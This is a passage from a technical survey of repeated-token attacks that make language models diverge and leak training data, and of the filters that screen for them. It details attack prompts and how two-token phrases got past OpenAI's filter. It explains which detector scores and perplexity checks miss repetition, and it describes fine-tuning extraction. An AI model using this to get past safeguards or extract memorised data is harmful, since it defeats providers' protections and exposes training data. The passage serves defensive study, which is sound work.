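The theorem builds on *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, in which Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that repeating a sequence's last token once more changes the final hidden state less and less as the sequence grows. They call this representational collapse. Computers store hidden states with limited precision, so at some length the states with and without the extra token become identical, and the model cannot respond to the two sequences differently. In Gemma 7B, the gap between the states was close to the precision limit after about 50 repeated digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

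Collapse explains why models miscount long runs, but it would not make a model stop repeating. If n copies and n + 1 copies lead to the same hidden state, the prediction stops changing. By the later theorem, the hidden state settles at that of a lone token. Small changes before it settles can still add up to a sharp shift like the one in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

The 2024 paper also gives a reason not to read too much into the theorem at ordinary lengths. Information from every token has to fit into the single vector at the last position, and some of it gets lost, an effect known as over-squashing. Early tokens lose less because their information can reach the last position by more routes through the layers. In the paper's tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 began to miss a zero at the end of a row of ones when the row reached about 300 elements, but it had much less trouble with a zero at the beginning.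 The text before a run can therefore still influence the answer after several hundred copies, even though under the theorem its influence eventually vanishes.

### How many copies it takes

Yona and colleagues found sink neurons in four models and report how many copies it took to create a sink in each.

| Model | Copies needed | Layer with the sink neurons | Number of sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
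| LLaMA 1 7B | 450 | Third | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | Second | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | Second | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | Second | 2 |

A detector's threshold can't simply be copied from this table. Llama 3 needed almost nine times as many copies as LLaMA 1, so a run length that affects one model may not affect another. The numbers also describe the internal sink, which may not appear at the same point as divergence. Pythia 12B produced unrelated text after only 50 copies of "as", and ChatGPT often did so after fewer than 200 copies of a word.

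The main evidence that these neurons enlarge the hidden states of both the start marker and the repeated tokens comes from switching them off. The researchers ranked neurons by how much each added to the start marker's hidden state, then set the strongest candidates to zero. In Llama 2, tested with 1,200 copies of tokens from the phrase "Another one bites the dust", both kinds of hidden state became much smaller. The same happened in the other three models.

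There is less evidence that enlarged states lead to divergent text. A patch that holds a sink neuron at its normal level kept LLaMA 1 repeating correctly in the paper's examples, but the paper does not report how often this works across many prompts. It also does not trace the disturbance through the later layers to the particular words the model outputs.

Some tokens did not produce a sink. In Llama 2, the hidden states stayed at an ordinary size during long runs of "Another", "bit" and "dust". This could help explain why repeating some words extracted much less training data than repeating others in the ChatGPT study, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that model's neurons.

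Yona and colleagues also found that some inputs without repetition activate the same neurons and bring the model to the same internal state. A detector that looks only for repetition will therefore miss these inputs. The researchers did not measure how often such inputs leak training data.

### Tests on other models

Yona and colleagues caution that the first-layer behaviour they describe was unique to Llama 2. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested the underlying idea on five open models, asking whether a first token becomes a sink because of the start marker, its position or the fact that it can attend only to itself.

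Changing the position signal in the first token's key made little difference. In Llama 2 7B, the share of heads that treated that token as a sink went from 93.1% to 92.7%. Forcing the 16th token, an ordinary one, to attend only to itself raised the share of heads that treated it as a sink from 0.7% to 84% in Llama 2 and from 0 to 51% in Qwen2 7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B v0.3. The start marker also attracted attention after being moved to the 16th position, so it contributes separately.

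These results support the claim that a token becomes a sink when its output contains only its own value. They give less support to the exact location that Yona and colleagues propose. Forcing self-attention in layers 1 to 3 reproduced at least 90% of the effect in every model, but forcing it in layer 1 alone had very little effect in Llama 2, so the marking may take more than one layer in that model.

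Kiya and colleagues then used repeated tokens to create the same condition without forcing anything. In Llama 3.2 3B, a sequence of 64 identical tokens produced massive activations at every position. When they inserted one different token near the start, the activations stayed large up to that point and subsided afterwards. Llama 2 and Qwen2 behaved the same way. The effect was weaker in Mistral and weakest in Pythia 1B, and in both it depended on which tokens they used.

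This helps explain why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could repeat words of two or three tokens thousands of times. Each position in such a run draws on several different value vectors, so it doesn't resemble a first token. But the same explanation makes Dropbox's results harder to account for, because repeated two-token phrases made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge. Those models are closed, so outside researchers can't tell whether sink neurons were involved.

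Saying that repeated tokens "become attention sinks" is also slightly misleading. Gu and colleagues had already found that when a whole sequence consists of one repeated token, no head in the Llama and Mistral models they tested treats the first token as a sink. They proved that all the copies have the same hidden state in models of this type. Both accounts can be true because every copy has the massive activations typical of a sink, but the copies share the attention that normally goes to one token. With 64 copies and perfectly even attention, the first would receive an average of about 7%, far below the 30% that counts as a sink.

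The result depends on how a model represents position. In GPT2-XL, which adds a separate position vector to each token, identical tokens have different hidden states from the start. Gu and colleagues found that 62% of its heads still had a sink at the first token when every token was the same, compared with 77% for natural text. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that Llama 2 and BLOOM lost the sink under repetition, while GPT-2 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss model kept it.

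Gpt-oss includes a learned term in the attention formula that absorbs surplus attention, so its heads rely less on the first token. This may be one reason gpt-oss-20b passed garak's divergence checks, and refusals may be another.

Other recent designs change how sinks form. Gated attention lets a head output nothing, which removes the reason for a sink, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*. A learned term like the one in gpt-oss may only partly remove sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token was still the main sink in some heads after such a term was added, and the developers dropped it from their final design. Because of these changes, repeat counts measured on Llama and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024 may not apply to newer systems, but none of these papers tests whether the models diverge on long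 repetitions.

Sinks do not explain every failure with repeated words either. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small Llama and Qwen models to count ten copies of a word. Three gave a wrong answer, though their attention patterns showed no collapse. The correct number could be read from their hidden states, but an MLP near the end of the network replaced it with a fixed wrong number. Ten copies are far too few, however, to test the sink explanation of divergence.

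### Why divergence sometimes leaks training data

All of this concerns why a model stops repeating, but Yona and colleagues say they do not know how attention sinks lead a model to release training data.

Their main example of a possible leak is weak. After 50 copies of "as", Pythia 12B wrote a short explanation of 3D printing, which the researchers call a rephrasing of a passage from a website in the model's training data. Both texts explain that software slices a digital model into layers, but they share no more than five words in a row, even ignoring punctuation, which is far short of a 50-token verbatim match. Any model trained on text about 3D printing could have written Pythia's explanation. LLaMA 1's divergent answers included repeated generic sentences about the 19th century in the United States, but the researchers could not check these against the model's training data because it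 is unpublished.

The simplest explanation is that a diverging model writes as a base model would at the start of a document, and some of what base models write is memorised. When Nasr and colleagues prompted nine open models with snippets of Wikipedia, between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output tokens were in copied passages. The rate in Gemini's divergent text, 0.2% to 0.35%, is within that range. A return to ordinary base-model behaviour could therefore account for all the memorised text that Gemini leaked.

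This explanation does not fully account for ChatGPT, which leaked training text at a rate of about 3%. Nasr and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model on the same data many times, and their tests on smaller models confirmed that repeated passes make more text extractable. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had memorised much of the same text, leaked at about a third of that rate when prompted with Wikipedia snippets. The difference may come from the prompts, since a snippet steers the model towards a particular subject, while a long repetition gives it little to continue from. No experiment has compared the two kinds of prompt on a single model while recording its sink neurons. Such an experiment would show whether the answers that leak are the ones in which the sink mechanism fails.

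## How a detector measures repetition

A provider can screen prompts for repetition without knowing exactly how repetition leads to a leak. The detector is a short algorithm that computes a score for how repetitive the prompt's tokens are and flags the prompt if the score passes a fixed threshold.

The provider also has to decide what to do with flagged prompts. F5's *Repetition Detect*, part of a commercial gateway that screens traffic to language models, can be set to either reject the request or pass it on with a tag that marks it as a possible attack.

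A suitable threshold depends on the model. Dropbox's *llm-security* (2023), a public collection of test scripts and results, reports how many copies of a short string, placed between two questions, made a model ignore the first question. GPT-3.5 ignored it after 124 copies of " I" or 272 of " a", and GPT-4 after 1,984 copies of " a". A limit of 1,000 copies would have caught the GPT-4 prompt but missed both GPT-3.5 prompts. For training-data extraction, even a limit of 124 may be too high, because the "poem" prompt contained only 50 copies and ChatGPT generated the rest.

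### Six scores and their cost

In the formulas below, N is the number of tokens in the prompt, xᵢ is the token at position i, and an n-gram is any n tokens in a row. In the entropy formula, f(v) is the fraction of the prompt's tokens equal to v, and the sum covers each distinct token in the prompt.

| Score | Formula | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run | Largest number of identical tokens in a row | One pass, almost no memory |
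| Top-token share | Count of the most frequent token ÷ N | One pass, one counter per different token |
| Repeated n-gram share | 1 − (number of different n-grams) ÷ (N − n + 1) | One pass for each n, plus a record of every n-gram |
| Match rate at lag p | (Number of positions where xᵢ = xᵢ₊ₚ) ÷ (N − p) | One pass for each lag |
| Compression ratio | Size of the text ÷ its compressed size | One pass over the characters, with more work per step |
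| Entropy | −Σ f(v) log₂ f(v) | Same counts as the top-token share |

The match rate at lag p compares each token with the one p places later, so at lag 1 it compares neighbours. A compression program such as zlib replaces repeated strings with short pointers to earlier copies, so repetitive text shrinks a great deal. Entropy measures how varied the tokens are. It is zero if they are all the same and log₂ N if all N are different, so a detector flags low entropy.

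All six take little compute. Checking a 100,000-token prompt at lags 1 to 10 takes about a million comparisons, which a single processor core can finish in a few milliseconds.

### Four prompts compared

The following examples show where the scores agree and where they don't:

- **One word:** " poem" 50 times, with a space before each copy.
- **A phrase:** " poem secret" 50 times. The phrase is two tokens in OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4.
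- **Empty cells:** a spreadsheet row of 50 empty cells, pasted as text with a space and a vertical bar (" |") for each cell. Each pair is one token.
- **A paragraph:** "The committee will meet on Tuesday to discuss the budget. The chair has asked members to read the report before the meeting and to send any questions to the office by Monday. If the report is late, the office will send a new date to members." Each word and punctuation mark is one token.

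| Score | One word | Phrase | Empty cells | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Longest run | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Top-token share | 100% | 50% | 100% | 12% |
| Repeated 4-gram share | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| Match rate at lag 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Match rate at lag 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Compression ratio (zlib) | About 16 | About 22 | About 8 | Under 2 |
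| Entropy | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 4.8 bits |

The longest run gives the repeated phrase the same score as the paragraph, so it misses the repetition. At lag 2, the phrase scores 100% because every token matches the one two places later. Lag 2 also catches the single repeated word, because repeats of the same token match at every lag.

A sequence with period p matches at lag p and at every multiple of p. A single pass at lag 12 therefore detects periods of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 tokens. It misses a period of 5, and it works only if the whole repeated stretch is well over 12 tokens long.

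Top-token share and entropy ignore the order of the tokens. A list of 50 yes and 50 no answers in random order would get the same two scores as the phrase if each answer were one token. But only about half of the answers would match at lag 2.

The repeated n-gram share detects all three repetitive prompts, even when the period is unknown. But it counts copies anywhere in the text, so ordinary documents that reuse wording can also score high. A document that consists of the same page twice would score about 50%.

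*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) offers some evidence on how strict an n-gram rule should be, although it studies outputs rather than prompts. It counts an answer as a loop if the same 30-token sequence occurs at least 20 times. Raising the minimum to 60 made little difference, lowering the share of looping answers from 76% to 72% for one small model. A looser rule, which required a 10-token sequence to occur at least 10 times, flagged many more answers, but nearly all of the additional ones were false positives, such as solutions that reused a mathematical expression for good reason.

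The 30-token rule would flag all three repetitive examples here if it counts overlapping copies, because a run of 49 identical tokens contains the same 30-token sequence 20 times.

### Repetition inside a longer prompt

Surrounding text dilutes any score that averages over the whole prompt. If the 50 copies of " poem" are part of a 5,000-token document, the match rate at lag 1 falls from 100% to about 1%, but the longest run is still 50.

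A detector can avoid dilution by scoring a short window that slides along the prompt, or by measuring the longest streak of matches at each lag. A streak of s matches at lag p means that s + p tokens in a row repeat with period p. The phrase has a streak of 98 at lag 2, so the repeating stretch is 100 tokens long. At lag 1, the same calculation gives the length of the longest run, so the streak extends run length to longer periods. Finding the streak takes only one pass over the prompt per lag.

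A program can also find the period itself. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for model outputs by finding the smallest n at which copies of a single n-gram cover more than half of the text. For the four prompts, this rule gives 1 for the word and the empty cells, 2 for the phrase, and no answer for the paragraph. The result for the phrase is fragile because " poem" alone covers exactly half of its tokens, so one more " poem" at the end would change the answer from 2 to 1.

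### Why no score separates the empty cells from the attack

The empty cells and the repeated word get the same result on every token-based score, so no threshold can separate the two prompts. These formulas depend only on which tokens are equal to each other, so replacing every " poem" with " |" cannot change the result.

The compression ratios differ only because " poem" has five characters and " |" has two. A row of 100 empty cells would score about 15, nearly the same as the attack.

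To tell the prompts apart, a detector needs other information, such as which token is repeating or what the rest of the prompt asks for. A provider could exempt symbols that are common in tables. But repeated single characters made Gemini models diverge in Google's tests, so this exemption could let through some of the inputs the detector is meant to catch. The rest of the prompt is more informative. A question about the spreadsheet's contents makes an innocent explanation more likely, although an attacker can add such a question too.

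### Counting tokens or characters

A detector can also apply these formulas to characters. If a prompt repeats " poem" 50 times, the longest run of tokens is 50, but the longest run of characters is 1 because no character follows itself. The repetition in characters appears at lag 5, the length of the word plus its space.

Character entropy is 2.3 bits for the word, 3.0 for the phrase, 1.0 for the empty cells and 4.1 for the paragraph of ordinary text. The phrase is only 1.1 bits below the paragraph, compared with 3.8 bits when counting tokens, because its two alternating tokens contain nine different characters, including the space.

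Token counts depend on spacing that a user might not notice. Someone who types "poem poem poem" puts no space before the first copy, which may make it a different token from the rest and shorten the run by one. The effect is much larger for "accomplishment", which is one token after a space and three tokens without one. If each copy is on its own line, no space comes before it, and the prompt repeats every four tokens, three for the word and one for the line break. A check limited to lags 1 and 2 would miss this repetition.

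A tokenizer can also shorten a run of repeated characters by merging them into fewer tokens. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary by repeatedly joining characters that often occur together, so common runs become single tokens. Several OpenAI tokenizers have a token for 16 hyphens, since lines of hyphens are common in code and plain-text documents. These tokenizers can encode a divider of 800 hyphens in at most 50 tokens. A detector that counts characters would treat the divider as far more repetitive than a detector that counts tokens would.

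In Dropbox's GPT-4 tests, the string that needed the fewest copies was a space followed by an invisible control character. It took 1,728 copies and 3,509 tokens in total, or about two tokens per copy. If the two tokens alternate, the longest run of a single token is 1, so a detector that measures run length would miss the repetition. Dropbox had this example in August 2023, five months before it found that two-token phrases passed OpenAI's filter.

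Dropbox concluded that searching for specific repeated sequences might miss some attacks, and suggested using statistics on single bytes and pairs of bytes instead. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and a plain English letter takes up one. Counting pairs captures some of the order of the text, which single-byte counts ignore. The repeated phrase contains only 12 different pairs among its 599, while the much shorter paragraph contains several times as many different pairs.

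Byte statistics need no tokenizer, so they suit a gateway that serves many models. Token counts are closer to the suspected cause of divergence, because the mechanism that Yona and colleagues describe depends on identical tokens, not identical letters. But token counts are reliable only if the detector uses the same tokenizer as the model it protects.

### Why perplexity filters pass repetition

Many prompt filters look for improbable text. They measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict:

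perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × [the sum of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over all i])

The perplexity is 100 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.01, and about 1.1 if it gives every token a probability of 0.9.

Researchers proposed these filters in 2023 to stop adversarial suffixes, strings of seemingly random tokens that a search program adds to a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts from such a search. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt with a real attack suffix was above 200.

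Their data also includes a small test of repetition. The search program starts with 20 exclamation marks as a placeholder, and some prompts still ended with them. These prompts had a perplexity below 18. Alon and Kamfonas did not count them as attacks because they had not got past any model's safeguards, and the final perplexity-based classifier flagged none of the ten in its test set.

Longer repetitions should have even lower perplexity because, as Wang found, the first copies in a run make further copies more probable. Suppose a model gives the first " poem" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each of the other 49 copies a probability of 0.9. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of about 1.3, far below that of ordinary prose.

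Scoring the prompt in short sections does not help detect repetition. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, divided prompts into windows of 10 tokens and flagged any prompt with at least one improbable window. This caught every adversarial suffix from the standard search, but also flagged about 9% of harmless instructions on average. With the made-up probabilities above, even the window containing the first " poem" has a perplexity of only about 2.8.

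Jain and colleagues also let the search program favour suffixes with low perplexity. The suffixes became less effective at getting past safeguards as they became more predictable, so evading the filter weakened the attack. An attacker who uses repetition doesn't face this trade-off, because the repetition that causes divergence also makes the text predictable.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same limitation in a later test of Google's Gemini with other attacks. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well on malicious emails that contained unreadable, machine-made strings, but poorly when the attack was written in readable language.

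Very long runs may be an exception, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct stopped predicting another copy after them. If the probability of each further copy in a prompt also fell below 0.1%, a window of such copies would have a perplexity above 1,000. A filter that uses the protected model's probabilities might then flag the prompt. A separate scoring model may keep predicting the repetition. The 20 exclamation marks in Alon and Kamfonas's data are too few to test whether it does.

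NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the documentation for the open-source library NeMo Guardrails, describes a check meant to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. The check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79. This score also rises with repetition. A repetitive prompt with a perplexity of 1.3 would be flagged once its length passes about 120, but so would ordinary text with a perplexity of 30 once its length passes about 2,700. In NVIDIA's test data, the check caught 31% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of other prompts.

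This check also takes much more computation than counting tokens because it runs a language model, a large version of GPT-2. NVIDIA ran the detector as a separate local service on prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens and measured an average time of about two seconds on a CPU and about a tenth of a second on a GPU. If that service fails, the library lets the request through without reporting an error to the caller.

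### Short requests to repeat something endlessly

None of these scores can detect a request such as "Repeat this word forever: poem", which contains no repetition. Dropbox used only eight tokens to ask GPT-4 to repeat " poem secret" forever.

A simple rule for catching such requests looks for a verb such as "repeat", "say" or "print" near an expression such as "forever" or "without stopping". If the request gives a number, the rule can compare that number with the run-length threshold. A request to say a word five times is harmless, but 10,000 repetitions would create the same long run as pasting them into the prompt.

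Checking a prompt against a word list takes almost no compute, but it misses paraphrases and requests in other languages. It can also flag harmless sentences, such as a question about why a recording seems to repeat forever. A small language model trained to classify requests could recognise more ways of asking, but it would also make mistakes, and the system would have to run this second model on every prompt.

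The provider can also apply the repetition scores to the answer, where the long run appears. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, has an optional rule that stops an answer when a pattern of tokens repeats too many times. The operator sets the minimum and maximum pattern length and the number of repeats that triggers the rule. With patterns of one or two tokens and a limit of 100 repeats, the rule would stop an endless "poem" answer well before the 250 or so copies at which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct usually broke off, and the " poem secret" answer after about 200 tokens.

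vLLM's developers added this rule to save time and tokens when a model gets stuck, and it is off by default. Breitenbach and Wood recommend a cruder safeguard for the same problem, a limit on the length of the answer. This reduces the cost of endless requests, but it prevents divergence only if the answer reaches the limit before the model stops repeating.

### Dropbox's promised detector and other available tools

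In March 2024, Breitenbach and Wood wrote that Dropbox planned to publish its internal repeated-token detector. They said it would work with LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building applications on language models, and promised another article about the detector.

Dropbox does not appear to have released the detector by August 2025. The company's public repository contained scripts that demonstrate the attacks but no detector, and its last code update was in May 2024. Dropbox's list of articles about language models up to August 2025 has no follow-up on the detector. In September 2024, the company described a commercial alternative in *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs*. It had chosen Lakera Guard, which checks prompts for several kinds of attack, after comparing products on speed, coverage and privacy.

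The open-source scanner garak uses some of Dropbox's work in a detector called RepeatedToken, whose documentation links to the Dropbox repository. The detector flags a model's answer if the answer is longer than 2,000 characters, contains what look like invented citations, or repeats any string of 10 to 100 characters at least three times in a row.

The last rule counts characters, so it can catch shorter units by grouping them. Two copies of " poem" make a 10-character string, so six copies trigger the rule. Fifteen empty cells written as " |" would also trigger it. None of the three conditions shows that an answer contains training data, and many useful answers exceed 2,000 characters.

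The jailbreak heuristics in NeMo Guardrails include perplexity checks but no rule that counts repeated tokens. A developer using open-source software may therefore have to write their own rule to detect repetition in prompts. The vLLM rule has a suitable definition of repetition, a pattern of limited length that repeats a minimum number of times, but applies it only to output.

The clearest example of a ready-made rule for prompts is in a commercial product, F5's AI Gateway. Its first version, released in February 2025, had four built-in checks, including one for attacks that repeat strings in the prompt. This check needs no graphics processor and flags text whose "repetition ratio" exceeds a limit, 5.0 by default. F5's documentation gives no formula for the ratio. It could be a compression ratio, but it can't be a simple share of repeated text, because a share never exceeds 1. If it is a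 compression ratio, the default limit would flag the repeated word, the phrase and the row of empty cells, and pass the ordinary paragraph.

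## OpenAI's filter for repetitive prompts

OpenAI has run a filter for repeated tokens on its own service since late 2023 or the first days of 2024, but it does not appear to have published the filter's rule. Outsiders have learned about the filter from two security disclosures, press reports and error messages that developers posted online.

### Two disclosures and two rounds of filtering

| Date | Event |
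|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 | Nasr and colleagues discover the flaw in ChatGPT |
| 30 August 2023 | They report it to OpenAI |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI's service still accepts a prompt with 16,000 copies of one token |
| 28 November 2023 | Nasr and colleagues publish their study |
| Early December 2023 | News sites report that ChatGPT refuses to repeat a word forever |
| 4 January 2024 | OpenAI's service refuses a long run of one token |
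| 8–9 January 2024 | Dropbox extracts training text with repeated two-token phrases |
| 24 January 2024 | Dropbox reports this to OpenAI |
| 29 January 2024 | OpenAI's service refuses a repeated two-token phrase |
| 19 March 2024 | Breitenbach and Wood publish Dropbox's findings |

Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days before they published, a standard period in computer security that lets a company deal with a flaw before attackers can read about it. It is unclear how much of that time OpenAI needed. Breitenbach and Wood write in one place that the filtering began by the time the study came out, and in another that it began afterwards. In their dated tests, the prompt with 16,000 copies of " dog" still reached GPT-3.5 on 26 October, 57 days after the first report, so the filter for that model probably started after that date.

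The second round was much faster. OpenAI again asked Dropbox to wait 90 days before publishing, but it soon confirmed the findings, and Dropbox saw the new block five days after reporting the gap. OpenAI then let Dropbox publish early. The second fix may have been faster because OpenAI only had to widen the definition of repetition in a filter that was already running.

The gap itself came from following the published attack too closely. The study concerned single repeated tokens, and OpenAI's first filter covered only those.

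### The error message and the rule behind it

Developers' software sends prompts to OpenAI's models and receives answers through an interface called an API. When the filter rejects a prompt, the API returns an error instead of an answer. A developer posted the error message in *Repetitive prompt error 400*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The message begins, "Sorry! We've encountered an issue with repetitive patterns in your prompt," followed by a request to try a different prompt. The 400 in the thread's title is the general web code for a faulty request. The message doesn't identify the repeated text or the number of copies allowed.

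The most informative test comes from another user in the same thread, who tried repeated greetings on GPT-3.5. A greeting of two or three tokens could be repeated up to 200 times, and the user posted a script that triggers the error with 201 copies. A five-token greeting repeated 1,000 times caused no error. The model replied that the user had repeated the phrase about 300 times and asked how it could help. The count was wrong but the reply was otherwise normal, so in this case the repetition passed the filter without making the model diverge.

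The rejected prompt contained roughly 400 to 600 repeated tokens and the accepted one about 5,000. This rules out a filter based on the compression ratio, the repeated n-gram share or the total amount of repeated text, because any of these would have flagged the longer prompt first. A filter that detects repetition only at short periods, perhaps up to three or four tokens, would explain both results. The user similarly concluded that the repeated unit has to be short.

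The numbers come from one user's experiment on one model family, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. Nobody seems to have published the limit for a single repeated token. If it was also 200, the filter would have accepted the original "poem" prompt and the shortest runs that affected GPT-3.5 in Dropbox's tests.

The filter evidently checks the input to a model, including the model's earlier answers, but not its output. In *Issue with Error 400 "Repetitive Patterns" Triggered by Message History*, from October 2024, a user describes asking a model to write "hello" 200 times. The model does so, and the application sends that answer back in the conversation history with the next message. The API then rejects the request.

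The filter also covers text that an application adds to the prompt. In *Server responded with a status 424 in Azure Open AI*, Yadav describes a GPT-3.5 application on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that searched a set of documents before answering. A question about "medical insurance policy" produced the repetition error, but longer versions worked. None of these questions contains repetition, so the repetition most likely came from a document that the search had added to the prompt.

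In another forum thread, *Error Code 400 for Repetitive Prompt Patterns*, several developers asked OpenAI to explain the rule but got no official answer. One found a word repeated many times in a row and solved the problem by deleting it. Another blamed a recurring pattern of full stops and line breaks, and guessed that OpenAI wanted to stop jailbreaks. In *openAI API Error*, someone tried to trigger the error, got random text from a chat model instead, and suggested that such output was the reason for the check. That guess fits what Dropbox had found.

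OpenAI's *Error codes* lists no 400 error for repetitive prompts. The only 400 error it lists is for an invalid service-tier setting. The closest thing to an official account of the filter comes from Dropbox, which writes that OpenAI verified the flaws and responded with "more comprehensive prompt filtering".

### ChatGPT's refusals to repeat a word forever

A filter for repeated tokens cannot catch a request to repeat a word if the word appears in it only once. About a week after the study appeared, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that the ChatGPT app had begun to flag such requests too, as breaches of its terms of service and content policy.

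Accounts of the filter's behaviour differ. According to Mezha.Media, which summarised the 404 Media report, ChatGPT repeated "computer" several dozen times before the warning appeared. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why* describes tests by Business Insider in which the chatbot politely declined at once. Chakravarti (2023), in *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat a word*, reports an error after a request for 505 copies of "dog", so the restriction was not limited to endless repetition. *OpenAI Says You're Not Allowed To Ask ChatGPT To Repeat Words Endlessly* describes failed attempts to produce the warning, in which the chatbot repeated the word for a while and then stopped.

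The polite refusals and the warning probably came from different safeguards. The model itself writes refusals in ordinary sentences, because of its training or hidden instructions, but a warning that interrupts an answer after several dozen words suggests that a separate program checks the output.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI had changed its terms. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation of its terms* found that the terms banned "automated or programmatic" extraction of data but not requests for repetition, and the warning stated only that the content *may* break the rules. ChatGPT gave Business Insider three reasons for the restriction: it could not perform endless tasks, repetition was useless, and such requests could seem "spammy". These reasons are weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation without information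 about its developer's reasons.

The API either did not have the same restriction or did not apply it to every phrase. On 12 January 2024, more than a month after the press reports, the API accepted Dropbox's request for GPT-4 to repeat " poem secret" forever.

### The server timeout

The " poem secret" request raised a different problem, because an attacker could use requests with very long answers to overload an application or run up its owner's bill. The model had used about a third of its maximum length when the connection closed after ten minutes, so Breitenbach and Wood estimated that a complete answer might take half an hour. A proxy, an intermediate server that passes traffic along, imposed the ten-minute limit, and Dropbox could not tell whether the model kept generating text after the proxy closed the connection.

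By 29 January, OpenAI's own server was ending these requests and returning an error that recommended a lower limit on the length of the answer. OpenAI had confirmed the training-data leaks, but it did not confirm that the slow requests were a bug.

The timeout does little to prevent a leak, because a time limit of several minutes would come far too late. In Dropbox's test, GPT-4 produced about 18 tokens per second. At that speed, a model would take about 14 seconds to print 250 copies of a one-token word, roughly the number after which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct stopped repeating.

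### Whether the filter is still in use

The October 2024 forum post appears to be the latest dated report of the repetition message. OpenAI still uses the error code invalid_prompt, which accompanied some of the earlier messages. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) records an incident on 29 July 2026 that the company resolved in under an hour and a half, but it does not mention repetition. OpenAI also rejects prompts for other reasons. In *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, for example, a GPT-5 user complained in August 2025 about an "Invalid prompt" error over a suspected policy violation.

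There is therefore no good public evidence on whether the filter applies to the models of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI may have removed it or raised its limits, or developers may have learned to clean their data before sending it. A developer can test the current model by sending a prompt that repeats a harmless greeting 201 times and seeing whether the API returns an error. A normal answer would show only that this pattern passes, because the limits could differ between models.

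The error on Azure shows that the check also applied to customers who used OpenAI's models through Microsoft. No other model provider appears to have documented an equivalent. Google's service evidently let many repetition requests through in 2024, since Nasr and colleagues could still make Gemini 1.5 Pro diverge. Companies can also buy protection separately, such as F5's gateway. Dropbox shared its research on repeated tokens with Lakera, which supplies its prompt filter, to improve the filter's detection, but this does not establish that the filter has a specific rule for repetition.

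### Blocking an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone could attack, and an exploit is a particular way of attacking it. The researchers behind the ChatGPT study objected that OpenAI had blocked their exploit without fixing the vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *Simple Attack Allowed Extraction of ChatGPT Training Data* reported that the attack no longer worked, but that the researchers saw two underlying flaws in language models: they can diverge, and they memorise training data. A filter on prompts fixes neither flaw, so a different exploit could extract the same text.

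Dropbox's two-token phrases soon proved Nasr and colleagues right about divergence. The best evidence that they were right about memorisation comes from their other attack, which fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo. They gave the fine-tuned model the beginnings of passages that their repetition attack had extracted, excluding those used for fine-tuning. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for more than 75% of them. The prompts contained no long repetition, so a repetition filter would not have rejected them.

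The researchers' original repetition attack had failed on GPT-4. After similar retraining, however, 11.35% of the tokens GPT-4 produced belonged to copied passages, up from 0.60%. Resistance to one attack is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has memorised. A filter makes memorisation even harder for outside testers to assess, because they may get an error message where they would otherwise have found a leak.

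The main argument for a filter is that it can be deployed quickly. A developer has to retrain the model or alter its weights to remove memorised text, and in 2023 nobody outside OpenAI had published a fix for the divergence. Meanwhile, the attack was public and cheap, and it required no technical skill. A filter could block it without any change to the model.

A repair for the repetition effect was published only in 2025, when *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* described a patch for sink neurons. The patch made almost no difference to Llama 2's scores on standard benchmarks. Applying it requires access to the model's internal activity, which OpenAI has for its own models but its customers do not. The patch addresses only divergence, so the memorised text stays in the weights, where other attacks may still reach it.

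The researchers' objection is therefore a reason to use other defenses along with a filter. Nasr and colleagues describe their repetition attack as patched but say the general problem of divergence remains. They expect the fine-tuning attack to be harder to block, because OpenAI would have to make significant changes to the service that lets customers retrain its models.

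## False positives and what they cost

A filter that stops prompts with long repetitions also stops some harmless ones. The share of harmless prompts that a filter flags is its false positive rate. OpenAI does not appear to have published this rate for its filter, and no outside measurement seems to exist. Most of the public evidence comes from developers whose ordinary requests OpenAI's service rejected.

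### Harmless prompts that triggered OpenAI's filter

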